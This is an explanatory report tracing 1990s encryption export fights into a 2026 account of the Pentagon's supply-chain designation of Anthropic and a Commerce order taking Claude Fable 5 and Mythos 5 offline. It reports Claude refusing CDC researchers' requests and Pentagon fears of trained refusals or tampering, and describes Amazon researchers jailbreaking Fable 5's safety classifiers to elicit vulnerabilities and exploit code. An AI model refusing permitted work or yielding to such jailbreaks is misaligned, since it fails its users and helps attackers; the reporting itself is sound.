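In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, gave away Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that let ordinary people encrypt email with public keys. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet, and in 1993 federal investigators began to examine whether he had exported a munition without a license. Zimmermann faced possible prison until January 1996, when prosecutors closed the case without charging him. Investigators could not recover the copies already abroad. Export rules did not cover printed books, so MIT Press published the program's source code on paper in 1995. Volunteers in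 Europe later scanned a newer version from printed pages and turned it back into working software.

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, a device that would encrypt telephone calls with a cipher designed by the NSA. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen in. Officials argued that the public would get stronger encryption than most people then had, and that the police would keep the wiretaps that courts already allowed.

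Few people wanted a phone whose encryption keys the government held, and foreign buyers had even less reason to trust it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could encrypt calls with the Clipper chip while defeating the feature that gave investigators access. The administration could not force anyone to buy the chip and abandoned it within a few years.

### Bernstein and code as speech

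In June 1992 Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish an encryption method he called Snuffle, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. He had submitted it as a mathematical paper and as source code, the human-readable text of a program, and he later added instructions in English. The department answered that Snuffle was a munition and that all three needed a license. In 1995, after Bernstein had sued, it conceded that he could publish the paper.

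Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly to make a political argument. The export rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into an output from which the input is very hard to recover. Bernstein thought this distinction was absurd and showed how to build an encryption program around any suitable hash function. His code left out the hash function, so it couldn't encrypt anything until someone supplied one.

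The district court in California ruled for Bernstein in December 1996 and again in August 1997, after the government had moved most encryption from the State Department's rules to the Commerce Department's. On May 6, 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the second ruling by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote the main opinion.

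Fletcher first considered whether source code is expression. She reasoned that cryptographers use it to state ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government replied that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can make a computer do something without informing anybody. Fletcher answered that a computer cannot run source code until another program, a compiler, translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that the machine executes. More importantly, she rejected the argument that "one drop" of function could cancel the protection of speech. She noted that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and said this should not allow officials to require licenses for speaking.

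If source code is speech, requiring a license to publish it is a prior restraint, a limit imposed before anyone has heard the speech. American courts are very suspicious of such limits. Commerce officials could refuse a license whenever an export might be inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests." Fletcher found that standard little better than none. Because officials with that much freedom can punish speakers they dislike, and applicants learn to keep quiet, Bernstein could challenge the rules as a whole without first applying for a license. Fletcher quoted a 1996 National Research Council study in which companies selling encryption admitted that they had reason to hide their complaints from licensing officials.

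The panel then turned to *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court decision on film censorship. Under *Freedman*, a licensing scheme for speech must set a short, definite deadline for decisions and allow a prompt court ruling. The censor must also go to court and prove its case. The Commerce Department had to decide within 90 days or refer an application to the president, but the president had no deadline. An official had to decide an internal appeal only "within a reasonable time," and no court could review the outcome. The scheme therefore failed on both time and court review, and the judges did not need to decide whether the burden of going to court applied.

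Fletcher stressed that the holding was narrow. The panel did not find that all software is speech, and it gave no opinion on object code. The government also had not argued that publication would cause direct and immediate harm, as it had against *The Progressive* twenty years earlier. But the ruling had a broad practical effect, because the judges would not edit the regulations line by line and so upheld an order that also covered encryption hardware.

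### The government's reply

Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that Bernstein used code to express ideas but thought that most people who receive encryption code want to encrypt data with it and have no interest in reading it. In his view, the rules regulated the export of a tool, and Bernstein should have challenged only their application to him.

The Department of Justice's *Petition for Panel Hearing and Rehearing En Banc* (1999) developed this into the government's strongest case. Bernstein had not been refused a license, because he had never applied for one. The rules did not restrict lectures, journals or even printed source code, which suggested that officials cared about what the code did and did not want to suppress ideas. Both sides agreed that a user could turn source code into a running program "with the press of a button." Judges could not sensibly review a license decision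 that depended on which ciphers the NSA could break, since the agency could not reveal that in court.

The point about court review is hard to answer. The exemption for print helps the government's case less than it seems to. It shows that officials tolerated scholarship, but it also let anyone with a scanner get around the control.

The full court never chose between these arguments. On September 30, 1999, the Ninth Circuit's judges voted to rehear the case en banc, which in that court means before 11 judges, and *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) withdrew the panel's opinion, which has had no force as precedent since. Bernstein's lawyer reported in *Bernstein case remanded to panel* (Cohn, 2000) that the court sent the case back to the panel in January 2000, after the government had rewritten the rules. The case then returned to the district court. According to a chronology on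 Bernstein's website, cr.yp.to, the government backed away from its regulations at a hearing in October 2002, and the judge dismissed the suit because the dispute was no longer concrete enough to decide.

A ruling that code is speech did survive in another circuit. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption code on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. It also held that national security can outweigh that protection if the government shows that the harm is real and that its rule would reduce it. The court sent the case back for a decision under the new export rules.

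### The rules change in 1999 and 2000

On September 16, 1999, two weeks before the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion, the administration announced that companies could export encryption of any strength to private buyers after a single technical review. The White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Export Policy* (1999) excluded only the seven countries on the U.S. list of terrorism sponsors. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put the policy into effect in January 2000, let companies sell retail products to foreign governments too, and added an exemption for publicly available source code. In October, officials dropped a 30-day waiting period and the remaining distinction between government and private buyers for exports to the European Union and eight other countries (Federal Register, 2000).

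The government did keep the technical review, reporting after export, and a check on sales of the strongest products to foreign governments and armies. The administration also asked Congress for $80 million over four years for an FBI center to help investigators deal with encryption, as Computerworld (1999) reported. The deputy defense secretary, John Hamre, insisted that the policy was "not a relaxation," a remark that the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, found puzzling.

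### Why the cryptographers won

The courts probably mattered less than the fame of Bernstein's case suggests. Judges kept the order in his favor on hold during the appeal, so the export rules stayed in force. But the panel's opinion gave the administration a reason to act before a higher court ruled against it. CIOL, a technology news site, listed the ruling among several pressures at the time, along with bills in Congress and industry lobbying ahead of the 2000 election.

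Commercial demand seems to have been the larger force. Forecasters expected sales of encryption products to reach $20 billion by 2002. IBM, Microsoft, Sun and Citigroup were among the companies that commented on the Bureau of Export Administration's new rule. Their lobbying gave members of Congress a business reason to support a cause that civil-liberties groups had been pressing for years. In March and May 1999, Commerce officials testified on encryption before House committees, one of which was considering a bill to loosen the export rules.

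Foreign supply weakened the case for export controls. The Cato Institute argued that strong encryption was already easy to obtain worldwide, so licensing mostly stopped Americans from selling what foreigners could buy elsewhere. Software was also easy to copy, and a program posted online could be in a hundred countries by the next day. The controls therefore hurt American companies more than foreign spies, though this did not force the government to drop them.

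The researchers were also lucky that the danger developed slowly. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign users had adopted strong encryption much later than he had expected, so the NSA lost less than he had feared. He came to think he should have asked how quickly good encryption could protect American companies. Hellman also had regrets. He still believed he had mostly been right to publish, but he admitted that ego had driven him and that he might have behaved the same way over something as bad as nuclear weapons.

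### What a closed AI developer has and lacks

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers has plenty of commercial demand and can find supporters in Congress, though perhaps fewer than the cryptographers had. The encryption rules hurt IBM, Microsoft and Sun alike, which gave them a reason to lobby together. An order against one AI lab, however, sends its customers to competitors, who may welcome the revenue even if they publicly express regret.

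An AI developer can also go to court, but the free-speech argument fits model weights poorly. The Ninth Circuit panel relied on the fact that people write source code for other people to read, and it did not decide whether object code is protected. Weights are closer to object code, because researchers study them but hardly anybody publishes them to explain an idea. Under *Junger*, the government could also answer with evidence of real harm, such as published tests of a model's hacking ability. The developer's research papers and public criticism of the government have much stronger protection.

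The availability of foreign alternatives is a weaker argument against controls on AI than it was against controls on encryption. By 1999, foreign encryption was good enough to replace American products, but openly available AI models still trail the best ones by some months. Officials can therefore argue that a control on AI would give them useful time, even if it cannot last.

A closed AI developer has none of the protection that PGP got from being easy to copy. PGP's users had the program itself, so nobody could switch it off. Customers of a closed model only have access to it, so the government can cut them off by ordering one company to do so, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. The developer could protect itself by publishing the weights, but it would give away its main product and lose every means of stopping misuse. It also has less time than a professor to wait out a lawsuit. Bernstein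 had a university job for most of the seven years between filing his suit and the hearing at which the government backed away, while an AI developer has to pay for its servers every month.

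## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, 2026

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, in 2024. On March 3, 2026, the Pentagon formally declared the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over two restrictions on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

### An approved supplier

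The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret projects, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). From March 2025, the department used Claude Gov, a version of Claude made for national-security work, through partner companies' platforms. In July 2025, it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

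Military users had looser terms than the public. They could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, and RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) adds weapons development. But the terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could select a target and fire without a human decision. Lin found no sign that the department had treated these two limits as a security problem before 2026.

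In the fall of 2025, the department wanted to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services, which left his negotiators little room to compromise.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Congress had written the surveillance laws before AI could sift so much information, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight without human control, given the harm a mistake could cause. These are mostly claims about what the model can do safely, which a supplier is well placed to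 make. Anthropic also objected on moral grounds, telling the court that removing the limits would contradict its "deeply held values." Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore less about any planned operation than about who should set the limits. The Pentagon thought the law already set them, while Anthropic wanted its limits in the contract so that they would bind later officials who might have other plans.

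### The threat to compel

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable," but said other suppliers had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other federal agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

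The two threats are hard to reconcile. The government could compel production only if it treated Claude as essential to national defense, and could exclude Anthropic only if it found that using Claude endangered national defense. Lin thought an official who really feared sabotage would not consider forcing the suspected saboteur to supply software.

One reasonable reply is that a product can be both indispensable and unreliable, and that an army depending on such a product has good reason either to secure the supply or to end its dependence. That would explain Hegseth's choice if he was worried that Anthropic would withdraw its cooperation, but not if he feared that it would secretly tamper with the model, because a company working under compulsion has more reason to tamper. In California, the Pentagon later relied on the fear of tampering.

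Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said the company "cannot in good conscience" grant the access demanded. Lawfare, a national-security law publication, reported that by February 27 the administration had apparently dropped the idea of forcing Anthropic to comply.

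### Six days from the ultimatum's end to the removal order

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and other agencies six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and threatened civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during the changeover.

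A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He wrote that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company. Taken literally, that would have barred a cloud provider with a defense contract from renting Anthropic a server.

Federal agencies obeyed quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once, and the State Department messaged staff to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP." The Treasury, Veterans Affairs and the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons followed within days.

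OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon hours after the break, which confirmed Hegseth's remark about other suppliers. In a memo to his staff, which the news site The Information published on March 4, Amodei called a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater." Amodei was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract. He also wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic because the company had supported regulation and had not supported Trump.

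The department completed the legal paperwork after the announcement. On Monday, March 2, Michael finished a four-page memo on the risks, and on March 3 Hegseth signed determinations under two laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and FASCSA. Anthropic received the notices on March 4. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." On March 5 the department's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in defense work. The order was narrower than Hegseth's post because contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers. But Hegseth never withdrew the post, and law firms were already advising contractors to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic.

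### How Anthropic restricts Claude, and why the Pentagon worried

Anthropic uses training, monitoring software and contract terms to limit what people do with Claude. Training makes Claude refuse some requests, such as help with biological weapons, and follow written principles that Anthropic calls a constitution. The monitoring software can block harmful activity on the commercial version as it happens, but on Claude Gov it only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. The disputed bans on surveillance and autonomous weapons were contract terms, which users promised to obey.

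The Pentagon worried that Anthropic would use training to enforce the contract terms. Nobody can read a model's weights and list everything it will refuse, so a customer has to trust whoever trained it. If the customer and the developer disagree about permitted uses, the developer can train the next model to refuse the uses it opposes. A missile supplier that disapproved of a war could stop deliveries, but the missiles already in storage would still work as designed. By contrast, an army that replaces its AI model every few months gives the supplier a chance to change the model's behavior each time.

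Officials cited three incidents to support this concern. In 2025, Claude refused requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). At a meeting on December 4, 2025, according to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. Then an Anthropic executive, talking to one of the Pentagon's software vendors, questioned the use of Claude in a military operation overseas. RedState reports that Anthropic gave the court press articles identifying the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

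Each incident has an innocent explanation. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, which has stricter rules. The phone call was an offer to relax a rule, though waiting for an answer during an attack would still be a problem. After the questions about the overseas operation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use of its tools. Michael identified nothing anyone at the company had done to stop it.

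Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the administration, filed the only outside brief on the government's side of the appeal. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepted that officials cannot end judicial review by invoking national security, but argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical software reserves control over lawful military uses. This argument is better than the one in Michael's memo because it does not depend on anyone at Anthropic being a saboteur.

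Michael's memo also claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. Anthropic's head of public-sector work replied in a sworn statement that a deployed model is fixed, and that the company cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. To change anything, Anthropic must train a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before approving it. The government submitted no contrary evidence. Michael told the court on March 17 that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk of updates. By summer the government accepted that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

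Testing before deployment should catch a new model that openly refuses to help with targeting, but it is less certain to catch behavior that appears only in rare circumstances. The problem that still concerned the Pentagon was therefore technically possible, but the concern applied equally to the suppliers that would replace Anthropic.

### The two laws compared

In 2010, Congress passed the law that became § 3252, when it was worried about attacks on military systems through the global supply of parts and software. In 2018, it passed FASCSA, which gave the power to other agencies as well. The table compares § 3252 as Lin quotes it with FASCSA as it appears in the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

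| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | FASCSA, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" |
| To what | A national-security system, from its design to its maintenance | Covered information technology, from its design to its retirement |
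| With what effect | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" how the system works | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" how the product works, or the information on it |
| Required written findings | Exclusion is necessary, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Other safeguards | Consultation with officials, and notice to Congress with a discussion of milder measures | Notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, which an agency head may delay for an urgent national-security interest |
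| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice |

An "adversary" is somebody hostile, and to "subvert" a system is to undermine it. A supplier that publishes its restrictions and argues for them in contract talks is hard to describe as doing either. FASCSA omits both words, which helps the government a great deal, but it keeps "sabotage" and "maliciously" alongside the broader "manipulate." Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about how far those two words narrow the meaning of "manipulate."

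Unlike § 3252, FASCSA also gives a supplier the right to respond before the agency decides. Hegseth used an exception to skip this step, finding that the matter was too urgent to wait. Yet he let his department continue using Claude for up to six months, and his under secretary was still negotiating to keep it.

### Judge Lin finds retaliation

Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. The LessWrong commentary *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules* reported that Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26 and delayed its effect for seven days. The injunction blocked Trump's directive, Hegseth's directive and the § 3252 designation while the case continued. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from switching suppliers by ordinary means. The government appealed on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency order to suspend the injunction.

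On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Her main finding was retaliation. To prove it in her circuit, a plaintiff must show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government must then prove that it would have done the same thing anyway.

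Lin found the motive in the officials' words. Hegseth had complained of "arrogance," "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling." Michael had written that Anthropic's risk level rose because of its public statements and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press." Trump and Hegseth had announced the punishment on social media before anyone had prepared the findings. Lin thought announcing it that early made little sense unless they were trying to make a public example of the company.

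The government answered that Anthropic had argued for AI safety for years without being penalized, and that the dispute began only when it rejected the contract term. Lin was not persuaded, because the limits had been in force for two years while officials praised Claude and gave Anthropic clearances. The government's lawyers had also written that the Pentagon feared Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin reasoned that, if so, Anthropic could not have avoided the penalties by signing on February 27.

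The Pentagon's actions suggest that last point is wrong. On February 24, two days before Amodei publicly refused the term, Hegseth had promised to act only if Anthropic refused it, and Michael was still trying to get an agreement on March 4. Both facts suggest that signing would have ended the matter. Lin answered that the dispute was already in the newspapers when Hegseth made his threat, and that officials were punishing Anthropic in public while they bargained with it in private. She may well be right about their motives. The breadth of the measures is stronger evidence for her conclusion than their timing, because Anthropic's refusal to sell the military unrestricted AI does not explain why the National Endowment for the Arts should stop using its chatbot.

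Lin then considered whether Anthropic met the definition in § 3252. She read it as aimed at covert acts and found that the government had no specific reason to expect one. Hegseth stated that milder measures were unavailable, but nothing showed that he had considered any, and his letters to Congress left out the discussion the law requires. The designation also broke the Pentagon's own regulations, which call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael had written it instead, while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

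She also ruled that the government had denied Anthropic due process, which required fair notice and a chance to reply before the company lost its right to compete for government work. She thought a reply could have changed the result because the Pentagon's main fear was based on a mistake about how deployed models work. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to order the ban on all commercial activity.

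Lin set aside Hegseth's directive and the § 3252 designation and granted a permanent injunction. However, she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's directive exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled for some agencies that had taken no action or only temporary steps. The government could still end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

### The D.C. Circuit and the word "manipulate"

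On April 8, three judges of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion while they considered Anthropic's FASCSA case. In a four-page ruling, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*). The United States was then at war with Iran. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, and agreed to hear the case quickly.

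On September 25 the same panel upheld the exclusion 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude within the meaning of FASCSA when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. Anthropic had argued that "manipulate" must mean something sinister because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously." Katsas noted that the definition uses "manipulate" twice and that the word does not always imply bad intent. He took it to mean "arrange, operate, or control," according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. He had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions," RedState reported, but he read the law as making a supplier's motives irrelevant. He added that Anthropic's restrictions made manipulation a "certainty," not just a risk.

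The D.C. Circuit found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision in the restrictions trained into Claude, its past refusals of requests from government users, and the argument over the overseas operation. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explain that it was enough for the majority that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Katsas wrote that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training," as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that a defense system using Claude would "fail to engage."

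Lin found nearly the opposite, treating the Pentagon's usage policy as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Both can be right if Lin was describing the model already on the Pentagon's computers and Katsas the next one. But Katsas's argument still depends on predicting that Anthropic would train a future military model to refuse what the contract forbade, and that the Pentagon's tests would miss it. The best-documented refusals, at the CDC, came from a commercial model that the Pentagon was not using.

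Every software company decides what its product will and won't do, so the majority's reading of "manipulate" covers many suppliers. The law still requires an agency to find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would work, but this requirement protects a supplier only if judges examine those findings closely.

The majority treated the skipped procedures as harmless, reasoning that a chance to respond beforehand "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. That may be true, but as a general rule it would give suppliers the least protection from the officials who had most firmly made up their minds. Lin had rejected the same argument, citing the D.C. Circuit's own August 18 ruling on the Pentagon's listing of Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, as a military company. The judges in that case declined to presume that letting Hesai respond would have changed nothing.

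Katsas also rejected the retaliation claim. He and Lin probably disagreed partly because their courts were reviewing different measures. Lin was reviewing a government-wide ban, a boycott by every military contractor, and the § 3252 designation. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which is much easier to explain as a dispute over terms.

### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

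Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H.W. Bush appointee, was already skeptical of the Pentagon's evidence at the hearing in May. "For the life of me, I don't see any evidence of maliciousness," she said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In her dissent, she argued that Congress wrote FASCSA to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to cover an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat."

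She is persuasive about what Congress intended. The majority has the plainer reading of "any person," since Congress could have used the word "adversary" from § 3252 if it wanted to reach only hostile foreigners. But even if FASCSA covers American companies, it does not necessarily cover every restriction they disclose to a customer. Congress could have chosen "any person" to reach a compromised American supplier, or a foreign agent working inside one, without intending to treat contract disputes as security threats.

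On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel to reconsider its ruling, or the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor." It also argued that Hegseth had bypassed the law's protections for suppliers, that the ruling conflicted with the court's earlier decisions on due process, and that the panel had ignored evidence of retaliation.

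Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic before the panel, including one from former service secretaries and retired senior officers, one from former national-security officials, and one from former defense secretary Leon Panetta and the Institute for Security and Technology. The military veterans' support is notable because they might be expected to share the Pentagon's fear of unreliable software. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities. Four technology trade associations also supported Anthropic, which suggests that an order against one lab can concern the rest of the industry. Many of their members sell to the government and could face the same choice.

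On November 18, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. That argument is hard to reconcile with its officials' reaction to the ruling. Michael had celebrated it as a guarantee that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command," a principle that would apply to every contractor.

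Two days later the legal writer Samuel Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) that the full court would probably take the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, especially one about military procurement in wartime. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote.

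### What the exclusion cost

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, but Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars." Most of the expected loss would therefore come from other customers. The company predicted it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other clients with Pentagon work. These are forecasts from a party to the lawsuit, but the government offered no competing figures.

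Some losses had begun before the injunction. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it, and investors raised similar concerns. A partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for non-military work with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court of terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and of members who did not know what to do about products that already contained work done with Claude.

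Government lawyers replied that Anthropic was thriving. They cited an increase in its valuation and news reports from April and June of rising revenue. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was in force by then. But she had not blocked the FASCSA exclusion, so the company grew while it was shut out of new Pentagon work. This suggests that a frontier developer can survive losing the Pentagon as a customer. Hegseth's boycott was in effect for only about five weeks, too short to show whether a developer could survive losing every company that also sells to the Pentagon.

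Defense contractors still have to treat the FASCSA order as binding. National Law Review advised them to look for direct and indirect uses of Anthropic's products in their government work, and to check carefully what they are certifying when a customer asks for assurances. This can be difficult for a company whose programmers used Claude to write code or whose suppliers built it into their software. The 180-day period for removing Claude from the Pentagon's systems ended on September 1, more than three weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the department kept to that schedule, other companies were already doing the work by the time of the ruling, and a victory on appeal would have restored only Anthropic's right to compete for it.

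Accounts differ on what happened to the Pentagon's own contracts with Anthropic. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, reports that the department canceled them after the designation. But government lawyers argued in California that Anthropic's federal contracts had not been terminated.

Other officials kept working with the company throughout. On April 17 Amodei discussed possible collaboration on Mythos with senior White House officials. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency was deploying the model at about the same time. The agency is part of the Defense Department, which was meanwhile telling judges that it could not trust Anthropic's models. By June the government was worried about foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models, and the Commerce Department restricted the models under the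 export rules.

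## The export order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, June 2026

On June 12, while Anthropic was suing the Pentagon, the Commerce Department ordered the company to keep foreigners from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreigners from Americans, so it cut off everyone that evening. The controls lasted 18 days and ended in a settlement, before any judge had ruled on whether export law covers people who only type questions to a model.

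### A voluntary system, ten days earlier

President Trump had just chosen a milder approach. His June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary system for checking new models. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models." A developer could let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

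The order gave nobody the power to block a release, and Section 3(c) bars reading it as authorizing a mandatory license or permit. But it left intact agencies' existing powers under other laws, including the Commerce Department's control over exports. The White House had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

The Commerce Department already had an office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), that tested models before release and published some of its findings. The June 2 order does not mention CAISI. Within about a week, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security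 Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing models internally. Some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over the evaluations.

CAISI also kept losing directors. In April the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign within days of his starting the job, which some officials attributed to the feud with Anthropic. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. At the end of June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter from the senator asking the White House to let the center publish again. During the dispute over Fable 5, the civilian office best placed to judge the model's safeguards could not publish its results.

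### Three days on the market

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its program for finding and repairing software flaws, and released Fable 5 to the public. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor Fable 5's conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got just past the limit would still not have reached anything dangerous.

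Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private firms together spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking skills, though Anthropic had warned that somebody would eventually find one.

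Amazon researchers then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an attack. Amazon had a stake in Anthropic, so officials had little reason to dismiss the report as a rival's complaint.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the government's side. He said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make the model work as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, compared this with Anthropic's account, in which the tester had found a few minor flaws that other public models could also find.

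Neither Anthropic's statement of June 12 nor its longer account of June 30 mentions a request to withdraw Fable 5. If Sacks is right, the company had a chance to avoid the order and turned it down. But Anthropic wrote on June 12 that it had received only verbal evidence from the government, which would give a company some reason to ask for more before recalling its main new product.

### From a ban on foreigners to a worldwide shutdown

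Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. He required the company to get a license before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located." He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), but he did not explain what had prompted this fear.

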